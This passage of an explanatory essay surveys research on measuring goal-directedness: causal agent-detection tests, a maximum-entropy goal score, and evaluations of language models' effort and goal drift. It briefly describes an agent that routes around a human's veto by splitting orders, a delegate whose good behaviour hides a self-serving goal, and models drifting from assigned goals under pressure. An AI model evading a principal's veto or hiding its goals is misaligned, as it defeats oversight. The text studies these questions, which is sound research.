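1. Change one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and draw an arrow from it to any mechanism that responds.
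2. For each of these arrows, cut off everything that the first variable affects. If the second mechanism still responds, something cares about the first variable for its own sake.
3. Restore those effects and cut off everything that the second variable affects. If the response stops, it was there because of what the second variable could bring about.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the second variable a decision and the first a utility. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

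The program's policy changes when the mill doubles its deliveries, so there is an arrow from the stock's mechanism to the order's. If a landlord guaranteed Ada a fixed profit whatever was on the shelf, the program would stop responding to deliveries, so stock is only a means to profit. The policy also changes when profit depends on stock in a different way, and since nothing in the graph comes after profit, profit is not a means to anything else there. This response would also stop if the mill ignored every order, because orders would no longer affect profit. The order is therefore a decision, and profit is its utility.

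Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents learn about each change, respond to it optimally, and don't switch policies without a reason. If a real delegate fails to respond because nobody told it about the change, the experiment is at fault, and the result doesn't show that the delegate isn't an agent.

Ada's power to overrule the program is also a mechanism in the graph. In one of the paper's examples, a person may override an agent's decisions, and the agent's policy responds to how the person does so. If Ada began to cancel every order above 60 bags, a program that learned this might place two orders of 50 instead of one of 100. The test can show that the delegate takes her veto into account, but it treats the veto like any other obstacle and doesn't address whether she has a right to it.

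### Whether the designer counts

A thermostat fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) the same way. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy no longer changes.

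By this reasoning, Ada's formula belongs to an agent too, because she would have written 25 instead of 50 if she had known that the mill would send double. But Ada is the one who adapts, and nobody doubted that she was an agent. To test whether the formula is a second agent, we have to leave her out.

The same goes for a planning program with a fixed model, whose designers did the adapting. A program produced by training is a harder case, because the training process contains no person who could be the real agent and has ended by the time the program orders flour. Kenton and colleagues say that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires including the training process in the analysis, because simple agents get much of their direction from whatever made them. This makes sense for predicting what the program will tend to bring about in the conditions it was trained for. But whether it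 will cope when the mill changes its habits depends only on its present ability to adapt.

### Two agents in one program

Many learning programs have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to a simple case in which the actor's only goal is to choose the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's goal is to match its estimate Y for the chosen action to the actual reward R, so it maximises −(R − Y)².

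Suppose Ada's program works like this, and the critic estimates that a small order will earn £500 and a large one £800. The actor places the large order, which earns £700. The critic's score is −(700 − 800)² = −10,000, which it can raise by lowering its estimate. If the market then worsens and large orders earn only £400, the critic's estimate for them falls to £400 and the actor switches to small orders. But if we froze the critic's estimates at £500 and £800, the actor would keep placing large orders however much money the shop lost.

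The procedure finds two agents here, since each part makes a decision and they have different utilities. The actor is a delegate inside the program. Its entire goal is to score well on the critic's numbers, whatever those are, and it still passes the test. So on this definition, a part can be an agent even if something else supplies the standard it optimises.

The critic aims at accuracy and the actor at high ratings, so only the two together aim at Ada's profit. If we leave the critic out of the graph and include only the action, its results and the reward, the procedure finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate, with one more detailed than the other. They warn against a third graph, which contains the critic but treats the actor as a mere mechanism. Someone using it would conclude that the program isn't trying to influence rewards.

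The procedure does worse when two parties have the same utility. Kenton and colleagues tried it on the game in which a person knows what she wants and a robot has to find out. It correctly marked both parties' choices as decisions but assigned them all to one agent, because it groups decisions by the utility they serve. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it, perhaps by considering what each party can remember. Until they do, the test can't count the agents when a delegate shares its principal's goal exactly, and its answer isn't evidence that a shared goal makes them one agent.

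### Scoring a goal

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer, and using it requires the ability to change how the world works. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a score for how well a particular utility function predicts a system's decisions. It too starts from Dennett's intentional stance.

A utility function alone doesn't predict much, because a delegate may pursue it well or badly. So for each level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the delegate beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, these policies have the form

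P(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s])

where s is what the delegate observes, d is an action, and the sum covers every available action d′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the delegate chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score of a policy π is then

MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log P(d | s) − log 1/n)]

The maximum is over values of β, the sum is over decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and the average is over what π actually does. Subtracting log 1/n removes whatever one could achieve by guessing. (MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".)

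In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go only left or right, and it goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to the direction of the cheese, so the score is 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

We can use the score to compare Ada's goal, profit, with a rival goal of keeping between 20 and 69 bags on the shelf. Suppose each delegate chooses every morning for 100 days between ordering 50 bags and ordering none. The formula achieves the rival goal, since 50 bags are enough to refill a shelf with fewer than 20 and too many for a fuller one. For simplicity, the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1 under either goal.

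The same choice fits both goals on 70 days, and opposite choices fit them on the other 30. The program makes the choice that fits both goals on 65 of the 70 days, and the choice that fits profit on 25 of the 30. So its choices fit profit on 90 days and the shelf goal on 70. The formula's choices fit profit on 70 days and the shelf goal on all 100.

| | Score per decision for profit | Score per decision for 20 to 69 bags |
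|---|---|---|
| Planning program | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Formula | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Profit predicts the program much better than the rival goal does, and the reverse is true of the formula. If we had watched only on the 70 days when the goals agreed, both goals would have had the same score for each delegate. The formula also gets the highest score in the table, for a goal about flour rather than its own actions. Anyone who denies that the formula is an agent needs a further requirement, such as Kenton and colleagues' condition that the policy itself can change.

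The score doesn't distinguish helping from sabotage, because a delegate that chose the less profitable option on 90 days would also get 0.37 for profit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for anything that does worse than chance.

When a delegate's goal is to defer to its principal, we have to include the principal's wishes in the utility function. Suppose Ada wants profit on 50 days and local flour on the other 50, the two always require opposite choices, and her program does what she wants every time. The program scores 0 for both profit and local flour, but 0.69 for "whatever Ada wants that day". MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about systems that take instructions.

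Easy goals also produce low scores. In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four along each of two edges, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more of the possible policies would succeed. If almost any order makes money in December, the program's December profits are little evidence that profit is its goal.

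A theorem shows why it is hard to tell what motivates a delegate to serve its principal. Suppose Ben works for Ada, and his orders affect his pay only through her profit. Then his decisions score at least as high for the best-fitting goal about profit as for the best-fitting goal about pay. So even if he cares only about his pay, he will look as if he cared about her profit. To find out which he cares about, Ada would have to change how she pays him so that his pay no longer depends on her profit.

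Every score depends on which outcomes we measure. If we count a delegate's own actions as outcomes, any delegate that never acts at random gets the top score, which is the triviality objection again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. A low score may mean only that we didn't think of the right goal.

### Language models with assigned goals

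A language model is a program trained to continue text. When developers connect one to tools, it can carry out tasks, and somebody else usually states its goal in a written prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully such models use their abilities for the goal in the prompt. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

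Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A less skilled model can still score 1 by making full use of its abilities, so the measure separates effort from skill.

Everitt and colleagues first tested each model on separate parts of the task to estimate what it could do. For example, a model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful model would measure several times. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each task.

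Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was a step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property of each model, although every task involved blocks. All eight models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

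A low score could mean either that a model has too little of a goal or that it has too many goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly, and these aims compete with careful measuring. Similarly, Ben might count the flour only once because he wants to go home. The score measures how hard the delegate works for a goal, on the assumption that the prompt supplies that goal.

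This test doesn't suit Ada's formula at all. The formula can't count bags carefully when that is its only job and carelessly when it also has an order to place, so it has no gap between ability and effort for the test to measure. The planning program might have such a gap if, for instance, its designers made it stop searching for better orders after a second.

### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether a model keeps its assigned goal over a long task. They had each model manage a fund in a simulated stock market, with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. In the main test of outside pressure, each run lasted 30 simulated quarters, during which the model received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, such as complaints from investors in a low-emission fund that it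 should focus on returns. None of these messages directly told the model to change its goal.

The drift score is the fraction of its budget that a model invested in suitable stocks without the pressure, minus the fraction it invested in them under pressure. A model that invested 80% as instructed without pressure and 60% with it has a score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

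With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions, so the models drifted both towards and away from making money. Calling the goal the model's "one and only goal" and adding an instruction to ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

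In other runs, the prompt told the model to pursue profit first, as a means to reducing emissions later. Once it had raised enough money, it was supposed to sell its high-emission shares and return to reducing emissions. The longer the first stage lasted, the more the models kept pursuing profit afterwards. Arike and colleagues found evidence that part of the cause is a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the text. If that is right, some of the drift is more like habit than a change of goal.

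Some of what the score counts as drift could be deference. If investors email the model to say they want higher returns, a delegate that tries to do what its principals want may reasonably take this as evidence that they have changed their minds, while a delegate with a copied goal should ignore the emails. To tell deference from drift, we would need to know whom the model is working for and whether the people who wrote to it had the authority to change its goal. The stronger prompt doesn't settle this, because it gives either kind of delegate a reason to keep its original goal.

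The planning program wouldn't drift in this experiment because it doesn't read emails, and the formula wouldn't drift either. So resistance to drift is not by itself a sign of agency. It is more informative in a delegate that understands the argument for the other goal and could act on it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses the same simulation, building on Arike and colleagues' published code, and argues that pressure from the context a model works in can undermine its goals.

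*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour. The more capable a system is, the less we can infer about its goals from its good behaviour, because behaving well may also serve quite different goals. A fund manager who cared only about keeping the job might buy low-emission shares for all 30 quarters and so get a drift score of zero.
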